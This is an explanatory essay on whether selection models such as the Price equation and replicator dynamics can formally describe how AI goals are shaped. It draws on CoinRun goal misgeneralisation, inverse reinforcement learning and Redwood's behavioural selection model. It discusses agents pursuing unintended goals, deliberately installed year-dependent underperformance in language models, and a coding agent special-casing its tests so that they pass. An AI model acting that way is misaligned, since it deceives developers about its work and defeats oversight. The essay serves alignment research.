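# Can selection dynamics be modelled formally for AI goals?

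## What a selection model needs, and why goals are hard to put into one

Selection is any process in which some variants gain share or influence over others because of their effects. The idea comes from evolutionary biology. Organisms differ, the differences affect how many offspring each one leaves, and offspring resemble their parents. Biologists developed a mathematical theory of this in the twentieth century, and people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed its vocabulary to say that training "selects for" certain goals in an AI system, or that a system's goals may "drift" as it changes. Whether these claims can be made precise depends on whether a goal can be represented by a term in the equations.

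A selection model starts with a population of variants, the alternatives being selected among. Each variant has a fitness, which measures how much its share or influence grows in one round of selection, and a trait that the modeller wants to follow. Transmission is the way that trait changes between a variant and its successor, apart from selection. The variants don't have to be alive, because George Price, the theorist behind the equation below, wanted a theory of selection in general. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) retells his example of a shopper who picks the good apples from a grocer's stock. The average quality is higher in the basket than in the shop, so there has been selection on quality, although no apple has reproduced (each apple's "descendant" is itself). If the shopper bruises the fruit while choosing, the resulting loss of quality counts as transmission, because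 it comes from a change in the apples and not from which ones were picked.

In AI, people apply the idea of selection to training, to self-modification and to competition among systems. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training runs the network, scores what it does and changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The variants may be single actions, whose shares are their probabilities; circuits inside the network, which gain or lose influence over its output; or whole models, when a developer trains several and releases one.

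In self-modification, a system changes its own program or weights, or designs its successor. The population is less clear here. If the system compares several possible revisions and adopts one, the revisions can count as variants. If it makes a single change without considering others, there is only a parent and a child.

Competition looks most like biology, because many systems compete for users, money and computing power, and some lines of systems grow at the expense of others. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines a program's fitness as the amount of computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants, and models the descent of programs as a branching tree.

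### The Price equation

Price's 1970 equation splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) gives the full derivation, which takes a few lines.

Let variant i have a share qᵢ of the population, a fitness fᵢ and a trait value zᵢ. Write F for the mean fitness, Σ qᵢfᵢ, and Z for the mean trait, Σ qᵢzᵢ. After one round, let qᵢ′ be the fraction of the new population that descends from variant i, and let zᵢ′ be the average trait value among those descendants. These definitions follow ancestry and ignore resemblance: if a parent without the trait has a child with it, the child still counts towards the parent's line. Fitness links the old shares to the new ones:

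qᵢ′ = qᵢ fᵢ / F

The change in the mean trait is the new mean minus the old one:

Z′ − Z = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ′zᵢ leaves the total as it was and lets the terms regroup:

Z′ − Z = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first sum depends only on changes in share. Because qᵢ′ − qᵢ equals qᵢ(fᵢ/F − 1), and because the average of f/F is 1, that sum is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, a measure of how far the two go together across the population. So:

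Z′ − Z = Cov(f/F, z) + Σ qᵢ′ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The covariance is the selection term. The second sum is the transmission term, which is the average difference between a variant and its descendants, weighted by the variants' shares after selection. Frank insists that this term covers everything the selection term leaves out, including lightning strikes and new food sources.

A population with a single member has no covariance, so when self-modification replaces one system with one successor, the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole change. Anyone who claims that selection shaped the successor's goals has to identify rival candidates.

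### A worked example

Suppose two versions of an AI model, A and B, each make up half the copies in use. Each copy of A has one successor in the next round, and each copy of B has 1.5 on average. B asks for confirmation before it deletes a file and A does not, so the trait value is 1 for B and 0 for A. A tenth of B's successors lose the habit, perhaps because later training overwrites it.

| | A | B |
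|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fitness | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share after selection | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Trait value | 0 | 1 |
| Average trait among descendants | 0 | 0.9 |

Mean fitness is 1.25, which gives the new shares in the third row. B's share has risen by 0.1, so the selection term is 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.10. The transmission term is 0.6 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.06. The mean trait value therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.54. A direct count gives the same result, since 60% of the copies descend from B and 90% of those still ask.

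The trait can also be fitness itself. If successors inherit it intact, the transmission term is zero and mean fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, here 0.0625/1.25 = 0.05, from 1.25 to 1.30. Harris derives this as a version of the "fundamental theorem" of the statistician R. A. Fisher. Because variance is never negative, mean fitness can fall only if there is mutation. The mean of any other trait can rise or fall even without mutation, depending on how the trait correlates with fitness in the current population.

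### What the equation leaves out

The Price equation holds for any two sets with a map from descendants to ancestors, which is why Frank once called it a mathematical tautology. Nowak and Highfield use the same word as a criticism, because they think people who use the equation believe they have modelled a system when they have only rewritten the change they set out to explain. Frank replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting one quantity in another form, and that the critics expect an abstract identity to serve as a concrete model. Baravalle and colleagues, in *The Value of Price*, derive the equation as a theorem from basic concepts and conclude that it describes evolutionary processes without explaining them. There is less dispute about forecasting, since anyone who uses the equation to make forecasts has to get the fitnesses and the transmission rule from elsewhere.

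Even then, the averages are not enough to predict a second round. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) makes the general point that following a trait over generations requires its full distribution, not just its mean. In the example of the two models, after one round 40% of the copies descend from A, 54% are B's successors with the habit, and 6% are B's successors without it. If a tenth of the carriers' successors again lose the habit, the mean after the second round depends on the fitness of that 6%. It is 0.561 if they keep B's fitness of 1.5 and 0.574 if they have dropped to A's fitness of 1, although the mean after the first round is 0.54 in both cases. The gap is small here but can grow with each round, and discussions of goal drift usually concern many rounds.

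A positive selection term also doesn't show that the trait caused the success. A company that keeps whichever of two models programs better also keeps that model's other behaviours, including those that played no part in the choice. Philosophers of biology still disagree about when the equation can be read causally. Glymour (2026) rejects recent causal interpretations by Okasha and Otsuka, partly because hidden common causes can make the relevant effects impossible to estimate.

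Frank distinguishes a forward use of the equation, which starts from known fitnesses and deduces the next population, from a backward use, which starts from two populations and works out what the fitnesses must have been. Both are legitimate, but it is circular to infer that a goal was fit because it survived and then explain its survival by its fitness.

Despite these limits, the Price equation has been applied to machine learning. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), Frank uses it to describe learning algorithms and natural selection in one form. The change in a system's parameters is the slope of performance, rescaled by a term for curvature, plus a bias such as momentum, plus noise. This is a substantial unification, and it brings training within the scope of selection models. But the trait in Frank's model is the parameters,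 so modelling goals also requires a map from those numbers to what the system is trying to achieve.

### Putting a goal in the place of the trait

Anyone can watch B and check whether it asks before deleting a file. The trait could instead be how much a variant wants some outcome X, with the shares and fitnesses unchanged and two raters scoring each variant between 0 and 1.

The first rater gives A 0.2 and B 0.9. B's share of the population has risen by 0.1 and A's has fallen by the same amount, so the selection term is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2) = +0.07. The second rater gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, and gets 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.02. The first would therefore report that selection favours wanting X, and the second that selection works against it. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and no further data on shares or fitness could decide between them.

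If two raters agree on which of two variants wants X more, they will also agree on the sign of the selection term. With three variants, agreeing on the ranking may not be enough. For example, suppose the variants have equal shares and relative fitnesses of 1.15, 0.55 and 1.30, and both raters agree that the first wants X least and the third most. If one rater scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, the selection term is +0.025, but if the other scores them 0, 0.9 and 1, it is −0.035. Unless fitness rises or falls steadily along the ranking, the sign can also depend on the distances between the scores.

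Disagreements of this kind are already in print. The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any degree of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It claims that among agents that compete and improve themselves, goals that involve intelligence and keeping options open have a "systematic Darwinian advantage". Another essay, *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, holds that training for high reward produces a capable agent but puts "zero optimization pressure" on its goals. In Price's terms, the first claims a positive covariance and the second a covariance of zero. They don't strictly contradict each other, since the first is about competition and self-modification and the second is about training. Neither gives a way to score the trait. The first lists findings that would count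 against it, such as agents that optimise for intelligence routinely losing to agents with narrow targets, but a sympathetic commenter still reported trouble making the claim concrete enough to bet on.

### Three meanings of "goal"

Part of the trouble is that people mean different things by the word.

One meaning of "goal" is a utility function that fits a system's behaviour. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an observer credits the system with a goal when its choices look like attempts to make that number large. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, says that his talk of an AI's fears and goals can be metaphorical throughout, because a capable agent that maximises an objective will act as if it had them. But behaviour may fit too many functions or none. A function that gives every outcome the same number is consistent with anything a system does. Grace (2022),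 in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears and pears above apples. No utility function fits this ranking, because it is circular.

People also use "goal" for a representation of the outcome inside the network that causes behaviour, so that altering it would redirect what the system does. This is a claim about mechanism, which one would test by intervening on the network, and it raises the question of what to look for. *Selection Theorems*, a proposal for research on what structure selection produces in agents, lists among its questions what data structure can represent an agent's goal, and gives utility functions as the most common choice.

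In the remaining sense, a goal is a disposition that shows in new situations. A system has X as a goal if it keeps bringing X about when circumstances change and the old routes to X no longer work. Researchers could test for such a goal by putting the system in an unfamiliar situation and seeing what it steers towards.

Grace gives an example that separates these meanings, although she uses it for another purpose. She describes a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which together reliably tidy a house. A utility function for tidiness fits the machine's behaviour in that house well. But nothing inside the machine need represent a tidy house, and there is no reason to expect it to find a new way of tidying in novel circumstances. It therefore has the goal in only the first of the three meanings. Grace calls such systems weak pseudo-agents,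 and guesses that the machine learning of 2022 produced systems closer to these than to utility maximisers.

So both raters may have been competent but measured different traits under the same name. If the first watched the models do familiar work and the second watched them in unfamiliar settings, B could score 0.9 with the first and 0.4 with the second.

### The sceptical argument

In her essay criticising the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival, Grace complains that "goal-directedness" is vague and that nobody has measured the strength of the forces said to produce it. These complaints provide much of the material for a general objection to selection models, which can be set out in premises as follows.

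1. A selection model of a trait needs a value of the trait for each variant, a fitness for each variant, and a rule for how the trait passes on.
2. For AI goals there is no agreed trait value.
3. There is no agreed fitness.
4. There is no agreed rule of transmission.
5. A model that lacks these implies nothing definite about which goals will become commoner, or how fast.
6. So selection models yield no concrete claims about AI goals yet.

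The conclusion is about the present state of the subject, and someone may still supply the missing parts. Those who object to it would deny different premises.

Premise 1 may require too much. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018), which applies the Price equation to chemistry, lists the requirements for quantifying selection: an ancestor population, a descendant population, a trait value for every member of each, and a map from descendants to ancestors. It leaves out fitness and transmission because they can be calculated from the rest. A developer with full records of which model came from which would therefore need only the trait values to measure past selection on a goal. If this is right, premises 3 and 4 are a problem only for forecasting. Research on selection theorems also departs from premise 1, because it studies what structure a successful agent must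 have rather than tracking the average of a trait.

The direct reply to premise 2 is to measure goals, and several groups have tried to do so with agents built on language models. A trait also doesn't need to have an amount to be modelled. Mann derives a version of the Price equation for categories such as colour and shape, in which each variant carries a list of zeros with a single 1 to mark its type, and the equation tracks the whole distribution of types. Goals could enter it as types, but observers would still have to sort the same systems into the same types, which is the problem of the two raters again. A modeller might answer that a trait needs a stated definition but no consensus, and that two definitions giving opposite signs are two findings, though a sceptic would still ask which finding is about goals.

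Premise 3 looks the most open to objection. Fitness is a property of variants, so nobody needs to work out the fitness of a goal itself. For many AI variants, fitness could be measured by reward in training, copies in use, or Harris's allocation of computing resources. A sceptic can still object that these measures may disagree, since a model may score well in training and sell badly.

Harris would also dispute premise 4. On his account, a program's successors are a mechanical consequence of the program and the computer that runs it, so a rule of transmission exists whether or not anyone has written it down. He considers talk of intentions unhelpful in this setting and avoids it. A trait in his model is any set of programs, so "the programs that pursue X" could be a trait if someone could say which programs belong to the set. His reply therefore establishes a rule of transmission for programs,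 but applying it to goals leads back to premise 2.

One can also grant the first four premises and deny the fifth, because conditional results need no agreed numbers. If a trait goes along with higher fitness and passes on intact, its average rises, whatever the trait and whatever scale it is measured on. A theorist can then look for circumstances in which whole classes of goals would meet both conditions. But Grace points out that these pressures are finite and that how fast they act on a given system is an empirical question. A result that gives only the direction of change therefore cannot show whether the change takes one training run or a thousand.

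## Reinforcement learning selects actions exactly but leaves the goal open

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and reward. Its uses include the later stages of training language models. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a game. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect. Many current systems do this with a policy gradient. They estimate how a small change in each of the policy's adjustable numbers would affect expected reward, then move all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises it. Within a state the probabilities must add up to one, so an action can become more likely only if others become less likely. The actions are therefore competing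 variants whose shares are their probabilities, and in simple cases the equations of selection describe exactly how those shares change.

### From the policy gradient to replicator dynamics

Take a single state in which action i has probability pᵢ and expected reward rᵢ, and let R = Σ pᵢrᵢ be the average reward. Agents of this kind usually hold a score yᵢ for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

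pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Differentiating this shows how the probabilities move when the scores do:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (dyᵢ/dt − Σⱼ pⱼ dyⱼ/dt)

An action gains probability when its score rises faster than the average score.

The ordinary gradient changes each score at the rate at which average reward responds to it, which works out as pᵢ(rᵢ − R). The natural gradient also climbs towards higher reward, but it measures the length of a step by how far the probabilities move, whatever happens to the scores. To get it, one multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the probabilities are to the scores. For a softmax policy, this matrix turns any list of numbers xᵢ into pᵢ(xᵢ − X), where X is the average of the list weighted by the probabilities. The natural gradient is the list that the matrix turns into pᵢ(rᵢ − R). The list xᵢ = rᵢ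 − R does this, because its own average is zero. (Adding a constant to every entry would also work, but the softmax ignores constants.) With dyᵢ/dt = rᵢ − R, the equation for the probabilities becomes

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − R)

This is replicator dynamics, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to its payoff minus the average payoff. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) prove the link in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* and give the version for finite steps. With a step size of one, each action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(rᵢ). Shares follow the same rule in the Price equation, with exp(rᵢ) as the fitness. Actions stay the same from one step to the next, so the transmission term is zero.

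Under the ordinary gradient, the same substitution gives a different equation:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ [pᵢ(rᵢ − R) − Σⱼ pⱼ²(rⱼ − R)]

Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and the better one has probability 0.1, so the average reward R is 0.1. Under replicator dynamics, the better action's probability grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Under the ordinary gradient, its score rises at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while the other action's score changes at 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. The average change in score, weighted by probability, is −0.072, so the better action's probability grows at 0.1 × (0.09 + 0.072) = 0.0162.

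| Probability of the better action | Growth under replicator dynamics | Growth under the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0162 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

A larger step size can't remove the difference, because the ratio between the two rates depends on the probability. The ratio is 2 when the actions are equally likely and about 50 when the better one has a probability of 0.01. The ordinary gradient can still count as selection, but an action's growth depends on how common it already is as well as on its reward.

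Hennes and colleagues show the effect in a game of matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner also has a third option that always loses. By the time the opponent switches, the learner rarely plays tails, and the ordinary gradient makes tails more likely again only slowly. As a result, the learner's total shortfall against the best fixed choice grows in proportion to the length of the game under the ordinary gradient, but stays constant under the replicator rule.

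### Where the result comes from

The connection between reinforcement learning and replicator dynamics is older than deep learning. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, started from Bush and Mosteller's psychological theory of learning from the 1950s. A simple rule of this type shows the connection. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. When an action earns r, the learner moves that action's probability a fraction r of the way towards 1 and shrinks the others in proportion. The probability of action i then rises by rᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when the learner takes it, and falls by rⱼpᵢ when the learner takes another action j. Weighting each case by its probability gives an expected change of pᵢ(rᵢ − R), where R is the average reward. Börgers and Sarin proved that the learning process converges to replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. They add in the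 working-paper version that this needs certain conditions, which a model of biological evolution does not.

Frank's 2025 derivation of learning algorithms starts from biology, with the Price equation applied to a population of parameter settings. As the population concentrates around its mean, the regressions of fitness on parameters become slopes, and the equation describes how a single setting is updated. A selection equation can therefore apply to the training of one network, without a population of networks. Frank classes the natural gradient as a hybrid because it combines the slope at a single point with a measure of distance taken over a whole distribution. Like the Price equation, his law does not predict what any particular network will learn.

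The equations are exact only under the assumption that the learner has the expected reward of every action at every step. A real training run samples some actions and estimates from those. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that sampling makes the two gradients differ more. A sampled update has to divide by the action's probability, to compensate for rare actions being sampled less often. This division cancels the factor pᵢ in the ordinary gradient, but the replicator version has no such factor, so a rare action can cause a very large update, which makes training noisier.

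With many states, the replicator equation can still hold within each state if rᵢ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action i. But that total depends on what the agent does later, so an action's fitness changes as the rest of the policy changes.

### What changes in a deep network

The derivation gave each action a score of its own. In a deep network, the scores for every action in every state come from the same weights, so a change that raises one score usually moves others too. In the rule that Hennes and colleagues propose for networks, the natural gradient covers only the last step, from scores to probabilities, and the ordinary gradient covers everything below it. For small steps, the scores then move according to

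dyᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ (rⱼ − R)

where Kᵢⱼ measures how far the weights that raise score j also raise score i. If every action has its own score, K is 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise, and replicator dynamics returns. With shared weights, an action can gain probability because of the reward that another action earned, much as a gene can spread because it sits beside a useful one. It can even gain probability in a state that never came up in training.

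A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this applies to goals. Suppose an agent moves left or right in a game where the reward lies at a coin. Its score for moving right exceeds its score for moving left by a·c + b·w, where c is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and w gives the direction of the end of the level in the same way. If both are always to the right in training, only the sum a + b affects what the agent does. The gradient raises a and b by equal amounts, so b − a keeps its initial value. If the coin is then moved to the left while the end of the level stays on the right, the score difference becomes b − a, and the agent's choice depends entirely on the initial weights.

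If the end of the level is easier to pick out, so that w is 2 or −2, the gradient raises b twice as fast as a. If a and b both start at zero, the agent will run to the end of the level when the coin is behind it, although doing so never earned it extra reward.

### CoinRun

This happened in CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character collects it, dies, or uses up 1,000 steps.

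Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to find out what such an agent had learned to pursue. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where the coin lay at a random point within reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than the reward its developers intended. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

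They then trained more agents with the coin at a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the failure much rarer, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

A character running to the end of a level will hit some coins by accident, so a raw count of coins can mislead. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin, and found that agents trained in the original way missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports a similar comparison, in which its standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. It describes the gap as plausibly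 due to the trained agent's skill at staying alive, since the agent did not change course for coins.

"Reach the end of the level" is a guess at the learned goal. Langosco and colleagues tested it by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which an agent reached the wall, it continued through, which fits "move right" better than "get to the wall". But the agents' second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So the two networks had learned different proxies for the coin.

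The experiment measures a goal as a disposition that shows in new situations. Langosco and colleagues also formalise this by comparing how probable a path would be if it came from an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it came from an arbitrary rule for acting. If the first probability is higher but the agent earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised. The method worked well in a small grid world, where it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent which walked reliably to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that a sensible starting probability for each possible goal is hard to choose.

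### The selection term between the two goals

We can treat "reach the coin" and "reach the end" as two complete policies, each with some share of the agent's behaviour. In the original training levels, perfectly competent versions of the two make the same moves and earn the same reward. Both therefore have a relative fitness of 1, and the covariance between fitness and having the coin as the goal is zero. The ratio between their shares never changes under replicator dynamics.

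Under the ordinary gradient, the ratio does change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that when several policies tie for the highest reward, any early lead among them grows. The logarithm of the ratio between two such policies changes at a rate equal to the difference in their shares times the amount by which their reward exceeds the average. Suppose coin-seeking starts with 20% of the agent's behaviour, end-seeking with 30%, and a useless policy with 50%. By the time the useless policy has fallen to 1%, replicator dynamics gives about 40% to coin-seeking and 59% to end-seeking, while the ordinary gradient gives 17% and 82%.

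The selection term between equally rewarded goals is therefore zero if fitness means reward. If fitness means actual growth in share, as in the Price equation, end-seeking is fitter here, but only because it was more common initially. Either way, the result depends on the initial shares.

The tie in reward also holds only between fully trained policies. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one or that give more frequent signs of progress. A half-trained agent that heads right may well earn more reward than one that looks for coins, and while that lasts, training selects for heading right. Inductive biases are the tendencies of a network and its training method to learn some patterns before others, and in CoinRun they had to determine whatever the reward left open about the goal.

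Nobody has a general rule for these biases. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did.

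Brown and Young nevertheless show that the outcome can be predictable. They trained 108 agents to seek one object, or one object and then another, and put each agent in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects. They used the choices to give each object a score, assuming that an agent's chance of preferring one object to another depends on the difference between their scores. For 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required the agents to be so consistent.

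Agents also kept some preference for features they had learned to seek in the first stage, even when the second goal did not include them. Swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. To forecast such effects, Brown and Young represent what the agent values with a few numbers instead of a network, and simulate how training would change them. In their analysis, each stage of training behaves much like a projection. The numbers change to satisfy that stage's constraints, and whatever the stage does not constrain stays as it was. Similarly, training the two-weight network leaves b − a unchanged.

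Their result weakens the sceptical argument because it provides a measurable goal and a rule for how that goal changes. But the result comes from small agents in mazes, where the researchers knew in advance which features could matter.

### Language models with several policies

Barzdukas and colleagues studied the selection of whole policies in language models. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. Each question was labelled A or B. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused to answer those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

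They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on B questions selected Bob instead. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version where the two characters reasoned in different languages instead of having different names.

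This is roughly replicator dynamics in a real network. Alice outcompeted Bob because Bob got no reward on A questions. But refusing B questions had no effect on reward, and it spread only because Alice happened to do it. A third character who answered under both labels would have tied with Alice in training, but the researchers did not include one. They describe their models as existence proofs and don't expect natural failures to look much like them. The experiment leaves open whether ordinary training ever gives a language model distinct policies to choose between.

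### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There are generally many, and they always include a reward of zero everywhere. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with different kinds of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of behaviours, and showed that some can remain even with unlimited data.

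The same ambiguity limits selection. Reward in training depends on what an agent does, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation earn the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states a general lemma that if a training environment fits both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different one elsewhere. The lemma does not give a probability for this outcome.

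*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes representational from experimental causes of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect any choice, as when every reward is doubled. Experimental ambiguity arises when two goals would lead to different choices in a situation the observer has not examined. The ambiguity in CoinRun is experimental, and the missing experiment is to move the coin.

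Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a deeper problem: an observer who can't assume that an agent is good at getting what it wants can't infer its reward function from behaviour alone. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

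This means that several accounts fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour perfectly. Its goal may be to go right, and it may be good at doing so. Its main goal may be to avoid going right, but it may systematically choose the wrong actions. It may have no preferences and run a fixed routine. Or its goal may be to reach the coin, but its planner may fail whenever the coin is not by the wall.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simplicity doesn't rule out the strange accounts. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A degenerate account, such as "no preferences, and a planner that always does this", adds only a few lines of code to the behaviour, so it is among the simplest that fit. A realistic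 account, which describes the agent's wants and biases separately, will generally be longer. And if a reward and a planner fit, so do the opposite reward and a planner that minimises where the first maximises, with almost no extra code.

The argument assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. It also assumes an observer who sees only behaviour. Researchers can examine a network's weights and activity too, which might show whether it represents the coin at all. People usually agree about each other's mistakes even from behaviour alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that did not come from observation. Langosco and colleagues make one such assumption when they treat an agent that avoids obstacles well as generally competent, and so attribute its missing the coin to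 its goal.

### Whether more varied training settles the matter

One reply is that CoinRun shows a poor choice of training levels, since the two goals no longer earn the same reward once the coin is moved around. The 2% result supports this, and theory is encouraging too. Amin and Singh show that if an observer can choose the environments, the number needed to resolve the ambiguity about an agent's goal grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem and the precision required. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that if an agent has an incentive to keep its choices somewhat random, observing it in sufficiently different environments or with two different discounts on future reward can also resolve the ambiguity.

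Both results assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. Without that knowledge, the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe can remain however many environments the observer sees, because the planner may make a different mistake in each. This may not matter much to a developer who only needs the agent to collect coins. If the agent takes the coin wherever it lies, it makes no practical difference whether it prefers walls and always misjudges them.

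In practice, the rarity of informative cases is more of an obstacle. Suppose coin-seeking gets a reward of 1 on every level, and end-seeking gets the same except on the 2% of levels where the coin has moved, where it gets 0. Their average rewards differ by 0.02. Under replicator dynamics, the odds in favour of coin-seeking then grow fifty times more slowly than they would if the rewards were 1 and 0, and even more slowly if end-seeking picks up some of the moved coins by accident. A long training run can make up for this, and the CoinRun agents trained for 200 million steps. But when Langosco and colleagues varied a reward's position within a region in one corner of a maze, agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

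*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training for average reward may leave a wrong goal in place. If the intended and wrong goals rarely favour different actions, a policy with the wrong goal is nearly optimal on average. The paper proposes training the agent to minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent earns in a situation and the most it could have earned. Doing badly in a situation then counts fully, however rare the situation is. Under idealised training, this method is provably robust against goal misgeneralisation. Existing versions do better than ordinary training but still sometimes fail.

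All of these methods need the informative situations to be available in training. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose training lacked them, by marking its tasks with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's answers for that year, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 improved its answers for 2026, but it still underperformed on 2027. The researchers had installed this behaviour on purpose, but a developer trying to remove it by adding variety would have needed tasks dated later than any in the training set.

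## The behavioural selection model of AI motivations

Goals that lead to the same behaviour earn the same reward in training, so something else must determine which of them an AI ends up with. In December 2025 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a general model of how this happens, building on a causal graph by his colleague Buck Shlegeris. The behavioural selection model rests on the principle that an AI will tend to have motivations that produce behaviour which gets those motivations selected. Selection can include both reinforcement learning and developers' decisions about which models to retrain, discard or release.

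### Cognitive patterns and their influence

The variants in the model are cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that affect its actions. Examples include a habit of checking unusual inputs and a routine for working out what a grader will accept. One network contains many patterns. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it, and selection favours a pattern when its influence grows.

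In a footnote, Mallen proposes a way to measure influence. Record the probabilities of the AI's possible actions, remove the pattern, and see how far the probabilities move. He suggests measuring the distance by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If action a has probability P(a) with the pattern and Q(a) without it, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

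Suppose a coding agent special-cases its tests half the time, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Without a certain pattern, it would do this only a tenth of the time. The pattern's influence in this situation is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. A pattern whose removal changed nothing would have zero influence.

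This gives the model a quantity that someone could in principle measure, but they would first have to decide which weights or internal activity to delete to remove a pattern. They would also have to choose the order of the two distributions, because the KL divergence depends on it. The reverse order gives 0.37 in this example.

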